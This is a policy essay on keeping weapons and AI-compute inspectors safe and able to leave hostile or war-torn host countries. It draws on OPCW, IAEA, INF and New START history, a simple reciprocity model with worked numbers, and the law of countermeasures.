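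On 27 May 2014, an OPCW mission was travelling to Kafr Zita, an opposition-held town in Syria, to investigate reports of chlorine attacks. It had negotiated a ceasefire and passage with both sides, but a bomb hit the lead vehicle, and gunmen then fired on the convoy and briefly held some of its members. Syria's government blamed rebels. The mission abandoned the visit and interviewed witnesses outside the country, and it still concluded with high confidence that someone had used chlorine as a weapon. A local ceasefire binds only the commanders who agreed to it, and there may be other armed groups along the road.

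At Douma, near Damascus, delay harmed the inspection more than the attack on the UN security team sent ahead of it. Reports of a chemical attack in the town emerged on 7 April 2018. OPCW inspectors began arriving in Damascus on 14 April, the day the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in response. By then government and Russian forces controlled Douma. Officials told the inspectors that security problems were unresolved, and offered to bring 22 witnesses to Damascus instead. On 17 April UN security staff went ahead to check the route. They withdrew from one site because of a large crowd, and at another they came under small-arms fire and someone set off an explosive. The inspectors first entered Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the alleged chemical attack. American officials suspected that Russia had used the time to tamper with evidence, which Russia denied.

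The gunfire at Douma shows that the danger was real, but the forces that cited the danger also controlled access to the site and had an interest in what inspectors would find. Inspectors need the right to abandon a visit they consider too dangerous. But if the host can postpone a visit on the same grounds, any order to preserve an AI company's logs should stay in force until the inspectors arrive.

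### Rotations at the Zaporizhzhia plant

The IAEA has kept a team at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine since September 2022. Russian forces hold the plant, and the agency's staff normally reach it from the Ukrainian side, so replacement teams have to cross the front line.

The IAEA's *Update 264* (2024) describes one such rotation, on 10 December 2024. In the morning, a convoy took the new team to a handover point on the front line, and the team travelled on to the plant from there. In the afternoon, a convoy returned to collect the departing team. At 2:05 pm, in Ukrainian-held territory about eight kilometres from the front, a drone hit one of the armoured vehicles from behind and destroyed its rear. The driver and a security officer inside were unhurt, and the agency completed the rotation the same day.

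Reuters' *Drone hits IAEA vehicle on road to Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2024) reports that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, called the strike a deliberate Russian attack. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia's foreign ministry condemned the attack. Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, named no culprit, but said in the IAEA's *Update 265* (2024) that whoever did it "knew exactly what was being done", since the vehicle carried a clearly visible logo. The drone was a type that explodes on impact, and it left no debris that investigators could use. Markings and notified routes help protect a convoy from being hit by mistake, but they also help an attacker who wants to target it.

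The agency kept its inspectors in place. Fighting forced it to call off a rotation in February 2025, and the next team eventually travelled through Russian-held territory. Ukraine protested that this violated its sovereignty. Inspectors' choice of route can therefore amount to taking a position on who owns the land. Inspectors visiting chip factories in Taiwan, which China claims, could face the same problem.

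Grossi has also arranged local ceasefires so that technicians can repair the plant's power lines. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA ceasefire enables Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* reported the seventh ceasefire, after the plant lost its only remaining line on 20 August 2026. Crews had to clear mines before the repairs could start, and IAEA staff monitored the work. The ninth began on 5 December, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Localized ceasefire in effect for crucial Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant repairs*. At the time, the agency was negotiating fuel deliveries that its experts would escort.

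These ceasefires work because neither army wants a nuclear accident. A rival might welcome a power cut at a data center, so AI inspectors who needed a ceasefire to get out would have less to bargain with. The IAEA's presence also hasn't kept the plant safe. Drone strikes killed workers there on 30 October and 9 November 2026. There might have been more attacks without the IAEA, but nobody can measure that.

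### Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined the attacks nine days later. Iran had accepted IAEA inspectors for decades, despite disputes over which ones it would admit. Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment facility at Isfahan on the day the bombing started, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). They never got there, and the agency still doesn't know exactly where the facility is.

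The IAEA suspended its inspections in Iran and withdrew its inspectors for security reasons, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. One team stayed in Tehran throughout the twelve-day war and left on 4 July, two days after Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. Since that month the agency has inspected only the Bushehr power plant, according to a statement by the United States, France, Germany and Britain in Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* (2026).

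As a result, the agency has lost track of Iran's highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which the IAEA estimates would be enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. In September 2026 the agency's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* quotes a November report in which the IAEA conceded that the attacks had created "an unprecedented situation" but still said it couldn't rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

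Iran's reasons for refusing access bear directly on inspectors' safety. On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said that inspectors could not visit the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the agency's request was meant to learn how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, asked whether the findings could help plan new strikes. He pointed to rewards the United States was offering for information about Iranian nuclear sites and scientists, according to *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats* (2026) by Al-Ahed News, a Hezbollah outlet. Russia and China joined Iran in demanding convincing guarantees against further attacks before inspections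 fully resume.

The four Western governments reply that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement on its own. They have the better legal argument, although one of them had bombed the sites. Iran has an obvious interest in keeping its uranium out of sight, but its suspicion has some basis, given how the United States used UNSCOM in Iraq, and any inspection of a bombed site reveals to the attacker what survived. Parties to an AI agreement would have to deal with this problem sooner. The IAEA lost sight of Iran's uranium for about 18 months, and in that time a determined government could train several generations of AI models.

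### Data centers as targets

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war began, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers. They hit two directly, both in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to AGSI, a Washington research institute that studies the Gulf states. Another strike damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation in April, and fragments from an intercepted weapon hit an Oracle building in Dubai. An inspector on site can therefore be in danger from a nearby strike or from the debris of an intercepted weapon.

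Iran declared eighteen large technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, legitimate military targets, according to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. The institute, at the US Military Academy, argues that strikes on these targets let Iran punish important American companies and the Gulf organisations that use their servers. Experts told Axios that data centers in the United States could also be vulnerable (*Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, 2026).

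Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that AI data centres are easy to attack because they are hard to hide and disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. The March strikes also cut power and set off fire suppression systems, which caused water damage. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop a long campaign with cheap drones. Brookings concludes that no agreement with the host can guarantee the physical safety of the computers, and the same must be true of anyone working beside them.

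An AI agreement could itself give a government a reason to attack. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows any party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should come first unless time is short. The attacker has to explain itself publicly but may wait until "security permits", and the Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards.

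The draft also makes the targets easier to find. Each party must gather its larger groups of AI chips in declared facilities and update a register of their locations and quantities every 90 days. Scher and colleagues note that concentrated chips are easier to watch and, if necessary, disable, which they think will help deter violations. The technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Najafi's complaint would be hard to dismiss, because the inspectors' reports would go by design to the two governments best able to carry out a strike.

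There is a serious argument for this arrangement, since inspectors could do little except report a violation if nobody could stop the violator, and a government that feared superintelligence might attack with or without a treaty. The draft at least sets limits and requires an explanation. But its precedents for Protective Actions include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. UN weapons inspectors stayed out of Iraq for almost four years after the bombing, and the IAEA still can't visit the main Iranian sites after the strikes.

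### Would inspectors prevent a strike?

Resident inspectors could deter an attack if the attacker had strong reasons to avoid killing them. The United States would hesitate to bomb a Chinese data center with American engineers inside, and any attack on a site with inspectors from several neutral countries would be a diplomatic disaster. Deterrence would be weakest when it matters most, because a government that believed its rival was hours from completing a superintelligence would probably accept the deaths of a few inspectors.

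An attacker might instead find a way to spare the inspectors. Scher and colleagues believe that attackers could usually shut down a data center without much harm to other people or property. Hitting the outdoor transformers at night would certainly be safer for the staff than bombing the main hall. But the near miss in Bahrain is a reason not to rely on such precision.

The attacker could also warn the inspectors to leave, as the United States did in Iraq. On 16 March 2003 American officials advised the IAEA to pull its staff out of Baghdad. The inspectors flew out two days later, and the invasion began on 20 March. The warning saved them from the bombing. It also alerted Iraq that war was close, but by then war was widely expected. Before a surprise strike on a data center, the attacker would have a strong reason to warn nobody, because a host that saw the inspectors packing could copy the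 model to another site within hours.

Regular evacuation drills could make inspectors' departure a weaker sign that a strike is coming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strike happens once every hundred years, that inspectors leave before each one, and that they also leave because of a false alarm once every ten years. A host that sees them go should put the chance of a strike at about 9%. If they also leave for four unannounced drills a year, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The drills would cost little, but they would leave gaps in the monitoring. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could finish a forbidden training run in under six hours, so cameras and sealed monitoring devices would have to keep working while the inspectors were away.

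A host that expected an attack might also refuse to let the inspectors leave. In May 1995, after NATO aircraft bombed an ammunition depot in Bosnia, Bosnian Serb forces seized more than 300 UN personnel and chained some of them to likely targets. NATO stopped the bombing, and the Serbs released their prisoners over the following weeks. At the end of August, once the UN had moved its most exposed troops out of reach, NATO began a much larger campaign. The law of armed conflict forbids both taking hostages and using civilians as shields, but the hostages in Bosnia did delay further bombing for a while. A host that needed only another week to finish a training run might consider a similar delay long enough.

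### Getting inspectors out

General wartime law gives foreign civilians a fairly weak right to leave. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets a state refuse if their departure would be against its national interests. A government could easily say this of an engineer who had spent a year reading its leading laboratory's code. Diplomats have a stronger right. Under the Vienna Convention, the host must help them leave as soon as possible, even in an armed conflict, and provide transport if they need it. An AI agreement should explicitly give inspectors the same right as diplomats, since the draft's articles on inspections and Protective Actions don't mention evacuation.

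The cases suggest several practical terms:

- The head of the team decides when to leave, without asking the host or her own government. The host may not treat the departure as a breach.
- The host approves an air route and at least two land routes in advance, because governments often close their airspace when a war begins, as Iran did in June 2025.
- The inspectors keep their own armoured vehicles, fuel and satellite phones, and live far enough from the data center to survive an attack on it.
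- A neutral country's embassy agrees beforehand to shelter the team and negotiate its passage. The host and the likely attacker both receive the route and the vehicle descriptions.
- A party that carries out a Protective Action must avoid any building where it knows inspectors are present, and must stop firing along their route until they are out.
- The inspectors can lock their records in a sealed store or take an encrypted copy, so that a search for papers doesn't delay them.

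The hardest question is what happens to the chips when inspectors evacuate. Under the draft, the host must switch off AI hardware whenever the technical body can't be sure that nobody is using it for something forbidden, and inspectors or approved devices must then check that it stays off. An evacuation could easily create that uncertainty. Letting the chips run unobserved would be dangerous, because a host could frighten the inspectors away and then start a forbidden training run. But a host under threat of attack might be using the same chips for air defence or to protect its networks, and would see an order to switch them off as help for the enemy. It would then have a reason to keep the inspectors from leaving.

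Negotiators could reduce this problem by requiring military computing to be kept in separate buildings and allowing other buildings to keep running existing models at reduced speed under remote monitoring. The monitoring devices would need their own power and a satellite link, and might still fail in a war.

The agreement should also set the terms of the inspectors' return before they leave. It could require the host to readmit them within, say, seven days of the shooting stopping at a site, and they would start by counting the chips. In exchange, the inspectorate would withhold from the attacker anything that showed how much damage the strike had done. That would mean changing the draft's rule that the United States and China receive everything. Without a promise to withhold this information, the host could make the same objection as Iran, with some justification.

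## How reciprocity protects inspectors

No outside authority could force China or the United States to release an inspector. Even so, governments rarely arrest each other's diplomats, even those they believe to be spies. The usual explanation is reciprocity. Each government has people and interests within the other's reach, and it expects the other to retaliate for mistreatment.

In *Reciprocity in international relations*, Keohane (1986) argues that without a world government, cooperation has to be compatible with each state looking after itself. He distinguishes two kinds of reciprocity. Under *specific reciprocity*, particular partners exchange things of equal value. Under *diffuse reciprocity*, states follow a general standard and trust others to do the same, without keeping a strict account. American and Chinese inspectors in each other's laboratories would rely mainly on specific reciprocity.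 An official of an international inspectorate would depend more on diffuse reciprocity, because her own country might have nothing to withdraw in return.

### What a breach costs the host

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments in which computer programs submitted by researchers played the prisoner's dilemma against each other many times. In a single round, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. The simplest program, tit for tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won overall because so many opponents scored better by cooperating with it than by cheating.

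Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of spy satellites. A government may leave a rival's satellites alone because the rival could shoot down that government's satellites in return. Treaties follow a similar pattern. In the Uppsala database, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found ten clauses that forbid interfering with this kind of surveillance and seven that forbid hiding things from it. All seventeen are in two-party agreements, where each side can respond directly to the other.

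A short formula shows when the threat of retaliation is enough. Suppose a host gains *G* once by breaking an inspector's protection, perhaps by seizing evidence of a violation. The other side responds by withdrawing benefits worth *L* to the host in every later period. The host gives the next period a weight *d*, between 0 and 1, compared with the present one. It gives the period after that a weight of *d*², and so on. Its total future loss is then:

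*L* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

The host does better by keeping its promise if:

*G* ≤ *L* × *d*/(1 − *d*)

Suppose the gain *G* is 10, the loss per period *L* is 1 and *d* is 0.95. The future loss is then 0.95/0.05, or 19. That is nearly twice the gain, so the host leaves the inspector alone, even though the gain is ten times the loss in any one period.

The weight *d* reflects both the host's patience and the chance that the relationship will last. A government that cares as much about next year as about this one, but sees a 5% chance each year that the agreement will collapse, has a *d* of 0.95. If the chance of collapse rises to 10%, *d* falls to 0.9 and the future loss to 9, which is less than the gain. A quarrel over trade or Taiwan could therefore put inspectors at risk, even if no one became angrier with them, by making the agreement more likely to collapse and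 leaving the host with less to lose.

Beliefs about AI could have the same effect. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance each year that AI will settle its rivalry with the other side for good, after which retaliation will no longer matter. Its *d* is then at most 0.8, and the future loss is at most 4.

### Weaker retaliation and bigger temptations

The formula assumes that the other side notices every breach, always retaliates and never stops. Each of these assumptions is generous.

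Reciprocity protects an inspector's person better than her files. An arrest is hard to hide because the inspector stops answering her phone, but copying her laptop in a hotel room may leave no trace. If the sending side would detect only half of such breaches, the host's expected loss falls from 19 to 9.5, and the host does slightly better by breaking its promise.

Retaliation also tends to fade as governments change, companies want their customers back, and another crisis takes priority. With the same numbers, the other side would have to withhold the benefits for 15 periods for the host's loss to outweigh its gain. If the other side gave up after ten, the host would lose only 7.6.

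Permanent retaliation would deter breaches more strongly but leave no room for mistakes. Nobody has established whether the explosives alarm at Natanz in 2019 was genuine, and a rule that ended all cooperation after one such incident might not last a year. Tit for tat has a milder form of this problem, because if both sides use it and one cheats by accident, they can keep punishing each other in turn. Letting an occasional breach go unpunished would break the cycle, but a host that expects this has less reason to avoid breaches.

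The sending side may not want to retaliate. If it expels the host's inspectors, it will probably lose its own and no longer be able to see what the host is doing. A host that knows this may doubt the threat of retaliation.

The host's gain from arresting an inspector also changes over time. The host gains little by arresting an inspector who has found nothing, but it may gain much more if the inspector has just found a forbidden training run that the host needs a few more days to finish. Ten years without an incident would be weak evidence of what the host would do in that situation. The host's loss from retaliation can vary too, especially if one side is far ahead in AI and has less to learn from its own inspectors.

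Fearon adds that governments have to bargain over terms before they can enforce them. If they expect the agreement to last, each will care more about getting good terms and may hold out longer. Expecting a lasting agreement thus makes a promise to inspectors easier to enforce, but it can also delay the agreement that contains the promise. The test ban talks of 1963, where negotiators disagreed over whether to allow three inspections or seven, are at least consistent with this.

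### Votkinsk and Utah

The resident inspections under the INF Treaty came close to meeting the formula's assumptions. For thirteen years from 1988, each side could keep up to thirty inspectors beside one of the other's missile plants. American inspectors watched every truck leaving the plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Each government had a similar number of people in a similar position and would have known at once if the other had detained them. The exchange continued after the Soviet Union dissolved, with Russia taking over the Soviet side.

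It also survived at least one serious dispute. In March 1990 Soviet officials moved missiles out of Votkinsk without letting the Americans X-ray them, because the two sides disagreed about how the American scanner should work. The United States protested, the governments negotiated a procedure, and both sides' inspectors stayed.

This is good evidence that rivals can host each other's inspectors for years, but weaker evidence that reciprocity was the reason. The Cold War was ending, the Soviet government wanted the treaty to succeed, and neither side had much to gain by harming inspectors who counted trucks. In the formula, *G* may have been small. It would be larger for AI, because the whole-lab inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes would learn far more than the inspectors at the factory gates did.

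The end of the arrangement fits the theory quite well. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under the START treaty until December 2009. By then the United States was not building a comparable missile for Russians to monitor in return. Russian officials objected that the monitoring was one-sided, and New START did not include it.

### Enemies at war

War is a harder test of reciprocity, because the two sides have already ended most of the cooperation they could threaten to withdraw. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, Morrow (2009) examined how states at war in the twentieth century treated each other's soldiers, civilians and property. According to *Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's later book, the data cover all wars between states from 1899 to 1991 and nine areas of law. For each pair of opposing states in a war, Morrow graded each state's conduct towards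 the other in each area, from full compliance to noncompliance.

In the 947 cases with enough evidence to grade, states complied fully in 41% and to a high degree in 32%. Compliance was low in 21%, and in the remaining 6% the state frequently committed major violations.

Enemies tended to behave alike. Morrow compared the grades of the two sides in 1,066 observations, counting each pair twice, once from each side. Both sides had the same grade in 580, and they differed by more than one grade in only 76. This could happen without reciprocity, for example if some wars are more brutal for everyone. Morrow therefore controlled for the area of law, the death rate, the balance of power and the type of government, and used a statistical method designed for cases where each side's conduct affects the other's. Reciprocity still had one of the largest effects.

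When both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, they responded to each other's conduct between 28% and 162% more strongly than in other cases. In those cases, a state's conduct got worse by about one grade if its enemy went from full compliance to none. Morrow also reports in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* that democracies that ratified a treaty were more likely to obey it, while ratification made no difference to the behaviour of other states. This suggests that China's signature on an AI agreement would reveal little about its intentions, but that signatures by both countries would strengthen the response to any breach.

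The area of law affected compliance about as much as reciprocity did. States obeyed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and those on civilians worst. Morrow's explanation is that a soldier can't use chemical weapons unless commanders supply them, while anyone with a rifle can kill a civilian. When individuals break the rules, the enemy can't easily tell whether their government is still trying to comply, and retaliation can spread.

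Inspectors are probably nearer the chemical weapons end of that scale. There are few of them, the host knows their names, and a decision to arrest one would usually come from senior officials. But a border officer or a company guard could start an incident alone. Morrow found that states responded to violations by individual soldiers at least as strongly as to those a government had ordered. He suggests this can make sense because pressure may persuade a government to discipline its own people. A host should therefore expect other states to retaliate for what a laboratory's guards do.

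Morrow says that responses generally did not match the violations that provoked them, so the results don't support a simple picture of tit for tat. He also found very little one-sided restraint. When one side committed frequent major violations and the other behaved well, the latter usually lacked the means to retaliate. He counted only seven cases in which a state seemed to have chosen restraint, all involving the treatment of the wounded.

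Chilton cites figures from the book showing that about 4% of prisoners from the western powers died in German camps during the Second World War, compared with 57% of Russian prisoners. Unlike Russia, the western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners. Ratification doesn't fully explain the difference, because Nazi racial ideology gave Germany another reason to starve Russian prisoners. Reciprocity can do little to protect people whom a host wants to harm for its own sake.

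Chilton also doubts how well the theory will predict future wars. Morrow based it on how states behaved in the two world wars, but almost every state has now ratified the main treaties, so ratification no longer distinguishes willing states from unwilling ones. Chilton concludes that pressing a reluctant government to ratify makes its signature less informative. The same would apply to a state that joined an AI agreement only to escape sanctions.

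Peacetime inspectors are in a different position from prisoners of war, and nobody appears to have collected similar data on inspectors. But the study makes reciprocity harder to dismiss, because reciprocity had some effect even between armies trying to destroy each other. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* argues that reciprocity still supports the laws of war where the treaties formally reject it, partly because soldiers want the enemy and the world to see them as lawful. This concern for reputation would matter most to inspectors from small countries that can't retaliate.

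### How New START broke down

The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before agreeing to pause them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The United States decided in June 2022 not to renew the pause, and on 8 August it told Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Within a day Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection.

Russia complained of a lack of reciprocity, saying that its inspectors and flight crews could not get the visas and other documents they needed to work in the United States (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*, 2022). Washington and its allies had imposed sanctions and travel restrictions after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The State Department replied that these measures complied with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspections. Some of the obstacles may have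 been real, but Russia went much further by exempting every site from inspection than it would have by asking for a visa or a flight route.

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty in February 2023. Newsday's *US retaliates for Russia's suspension of New START treaty* (2023) reports that on 1 June the United States responded by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, refusing pending applications and cancelling the standing clearances for their aircraft. The United States also stopped telling Russia where its deployed warheads and launchers were, and withheld telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight. But it kept notifying Russia of missile launches under other agreements, according to UPI (2023), which preserved an important safeguard against misunderstanding.

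The US State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called these steps lawful countermeasures. It said that Russia's suspension of the treaty was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by it. The United States had notified Russia in advance and offered to reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance, according to Meduza's *U.S. announces countermeasures in response to Russia's violation of New START* (2023).

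Russia did not return to compliance, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had used the only extension it allowed, and neither had inspected the other's bases for almost six years.

The formula helps explain why retaliation failed. By June 2023 Russian inspectors had not visited an American base for more than three years, so revoking their visas took away something Russia was already doing without. The loss it could still suffer, *L*, was close to zero. The treaty's end date also weakened the threat. With the numbers used earlier, the future loss can't outweigh the gain when fewer than 15 periods remain. A known end date can also undermine cooperation long before it arrives, because each side expects the other to cheat near the end and so has less to lose by cheating first.

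Neither side arrested the other's inspectors under New START, but with inspections halted, they had little opportunity to do so. The treaty is therefore a poor test of whether reciprocity keeps inspectors safe. It is much better evidence that reciprocity can fail to keep inspections going, and that each side's response can remove the other's remaining reason to cooperate.

### Why the Tehran hostages could not be lawful retaliation

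Under like-for-like reciprocity, a government whose inspector was jailed abroad could seize one of the host country's inspectors. International law forbids this kind of retaliation against diplomats. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice considered whether Iran could justify holding American embassy staff by citing the United States' conduct.

Thirteen days after militants seized the embassy, Ayatollah Khomeini decreed that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former Shah for trial and returned his property. The Court held that this approval turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Iran's foreign minister called the hostage question "a marginal and secondary aspect of an overall problem" of 25 years of American interference, including alleged CIA involvement in the 1953 coup. Iran did not appear before the Court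 or give it any evidence.

The Court said that these accusations would not have justified Iran's conduct even if Iran had proved them. It described diplomatic law as a "self-contained régime" with its own remedies for a host that suspects an embassy of spying. The host can expel the diplomat or, if the abuse is serious, break off relations and close the embassy. The judges noted that because the host can expel a diplomat without giving a reason, it doesn't have to prove espionage or decide where lawful information-gathering ends. They also warned that putting the hostages on trial would be another grave breach.

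The general rules on retaliation contain the same limit. The United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them. Under the articles, and the commentary on them in *Countermeasures*, a countermeasure has to meet several conditions:

- The other state must really have broken an obligation. A state that gets this wrong is itself in breach.
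- The purpose must be to make the other state comply. Punishment is not a lawful aim.
- The measure may breach only obligations owed to the state responsible, though others may suffer side effects.
- It must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- The state taking it must first demand compliance, and must offer to negotiate.

A state responding to a breach, however serious, may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or take reprisals that humanitarian law prohibits. It must also respect the inviolability of "diplomatic or consular agents, premises, archives and documents".

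The commentary distinguishes countermeasures from *retorsion*, which is unfriendly but breaks no obligation. Iran's removal of experienced IAEA inspectors from its list in 2023 was probably retorsion, because its agreement allowed it to object to them. Revoking the visas of New START inspectors would normally have broken the treaty, so the United States had to defend it as a countermeasure.

### Does the limit cover inspectors?

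The articles name diplomats and consuls but not inspectors, so a host could argue that it may suspend an inspector's immunity in response to a breach by her government. The drafters knew that other officials had immunities and could have listed them. Diplomats also have a special role that inspectors lack, because governments need someone to talk to in a crisis.

The arguments on the other side are stronger. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the same protection from arrest as diplomats, and a lawyer could reasonably say that this includes protection from countermeasures. If a host could lawfully seize a resident inspector over any quarrel with her government, she would be a potential hostage from the day she arrived, as much as a diplomat would be.

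Human rights law helps protect inspectors even if this argument fails. Locking up an innocent person to put pressure on her government is arbitrary detention, which a state can't justify as a countermeasure. It may also be a crime under the 1979 convention against taking hostages, which the United States and China have joined.

Inspectors from an international body have a further protection. If Iran had arrested IAEA officials in response to the conduct of the four western governments, it would have broken its obligations to the IAEA, which was not responsible for that conduct. The governments' breach could not have excused the arrests.

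The Tehran judgment's reasoning extends to inspectors only where their treaty gives the host some other remedy. A host with no quick way to remove a suspected spy has a better excuse for improvising one. The reasoning fits the INF Treaty well, because the host could have an inspector removed immediately. It fits the chemical convention less well because of the 30-day wait, and the UN's convention on immunities has no expulsion procedure.

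The law is least certain about inspectors' papers and equipment. Human rights offer only limited protection for a work laptop, and the articles mention only diplomatic and consular documents. A host might seize an inspector's computer as a temporary countermeasure and promise to return it, but the measure would hardly be reversible once the host had read the files. A treaty can settle the matter because, according to the commentary, states may agree to exclude countermeasures that affect particular obligations.

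### Retaliation by expulsion

If Chinese police detained an American inspector in Shanghai without lawful grounds, the United States could not detain a Chinese inspector in return, or threaten to. It could demand her release and, if China refused, stop Chinese inspectors from entering American laboratories, send them home and refuse new visas. It might also suspend the data it gives China under the agreement. Each of these steps could be proportionate, and the United States could reverse them once China released her. According to the commentary, a measure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same obligation as the breach or a closely related one.

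Governments already use expulsion this way with diplomats. In March 2018 Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats over the poisoning of a former Russian spy, and Russia responded by expelling the same number of British diplomats. When the United States expelled 60 Russians, Russia expelled 60 Americans. The matching numbers made each response easy to understand and gave both sides a natural place to stop.

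People without immunity are in much greater danger. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig, a diplomat on leave, and Michael Spavor, a businessman. China denied that it was retaliating, but it released them in September 2021, within hours of a deal with American prosecutors that let Meng go home. China did not detain Canada's serving diplomats. An AI inspector whose status was in doubt would have good reason to worry that the host would treat her as someone without immunity.

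Limiting retaliation to expulsion and suspended access reduces the risk of a spiral in which each side keeps taking prisoners, but it may also deter less. In the earlier example, if the host loses only half as much in each period from the lawful response, *L* falls to 0.5 and the future loss to 9.5, so the host again gains by breaking the promise.

Expulsion may even suit the host. A host government that regrets admitting inspectors could detain one, wait for the other side to expel the host's inspectors and suspend the agreement, and then blame the other side for ending the inspections. To deter that, the agreement would have to put at risk something the host values more than being free of inspectors, such as access to chips.

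## When one side is far ahead in AI

Reciprocity worked for the inspectors at Votkinsk and in Utah partly because the two missile plants were similar, so each government would have lost about as much as the other if the exchange had ended. American and Chinese AI laboratories may be less similar. If one country (the leader) has much better AI systems than the other (the laggard), they have different reasons to keep their promises to inspectors.

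### What a lead changes

A leader has less to learn from inspections. Its engineers would find few useful techniques in a laboratory a year behind their own. Inspections could still show whether the laggard was keeping to the agreed limits, which might be very valuable, but the leader may already know much of this from satellites, spies and chip sales. If the laggard threatened to expel the leader's inspectors, the leader might not mind much.

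The weaker side's inspectors would learn far more than the leader's. An engineer from the weaker side who spent a year in the world's best laboratory could save her own country's companies months of work. The leader's security service would see each day of her stay as a loss, and would have a reason to restrict her, search her laptop or find an excuse to expel her. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft agreement would give up the American technological lead and risk leaking sensitive information.

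But a lead also makes the leader's inspectors more valuable sources of information for the side that is behind. An American engineer in Shanghai who had worked at a leading company would know much of what Chinese companies wanted to find out. Detaining and questioning her could reveal more than searching her laptop.

Better AI would also help a host anticipate and deceive its inspectors. The host could analyse their movements and questions to work out what they suspected, then prepare for the next visit. It could also make false records more consistent, while the inspectors would have weaker tools for checking them. Physical evidence would reduce this advantage somewhat, because software can't hide large equipment such as cooling towers from inspectors on site.

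Finally, the leading side may expect retaliation to stop mattering. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary told the Wall Street Journal, "If we don't win in AI, then it's game over", according to the article *MAD problem*. A government that thinks defeat would be final may think the same about victory, and so care little about what its rival might do to it five years later.

### The condition for unequal hosts

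Suppose both hosts would gain 10 (*G*) by breaking their promises, and the weight they give the next period (*d*) is again 0.95. Each host's total future loss is then worth 19 times its loss per period (*L*), so a host keeps its promise only if 19*L* is at least 10.

The leader gets little from the exchange of inspectors. If it ended, the leader would lose only 0.3 per period, or 5.7 over all future periods, which is too little to stop it from breaking its promise to protect them. The laggard would lose 2 per period, or 38 in all, so it keeps its promise. The laggard's inspectors in the leader's laboratories are therefore the ones in danger. If better AI also let the leader hide half of its breaches, its expected loss from breaking the promise would fall to 2.85.

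To make the leader comply, the laggard would have to raise the leader's loss to about 0.53 per period. It could try to do this through pressure unrelated to AI. China, for example, processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and it restricted their export in 2025 during a trade dispute with the United States.

Now suppose there is also a 10% chance in each period that the relationship stops mattering, perhaps because AI has settled the rivalry. The weight *d* falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and the multiplier drops from 19 to about 5.9. Two equal hosts that would each lose 1 per period now expect to lose only 5.9 in total, so both break their promises.

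| Host | Gain *G* | Loss per period *L* | Weight *d* | Future loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 5.7 | Breaks promise |
| Laggard | 10 | 2 | 0.95 | 38 | Keeps promise |
| Either of two equals | 10 | 1 | 0.95 | 19 | Keeps promise |
| Either of two equals | 10 | 1 | 0.855 | 5.9 | Breaks promise |
| Laggard | 10 | 2 | 0.855 | 11.8 | Keeps promise |
| Laggard with more to gain | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | 38 | Breaks promise |
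| Leader with less to gain | 5 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 5.7 | Keeps promise |

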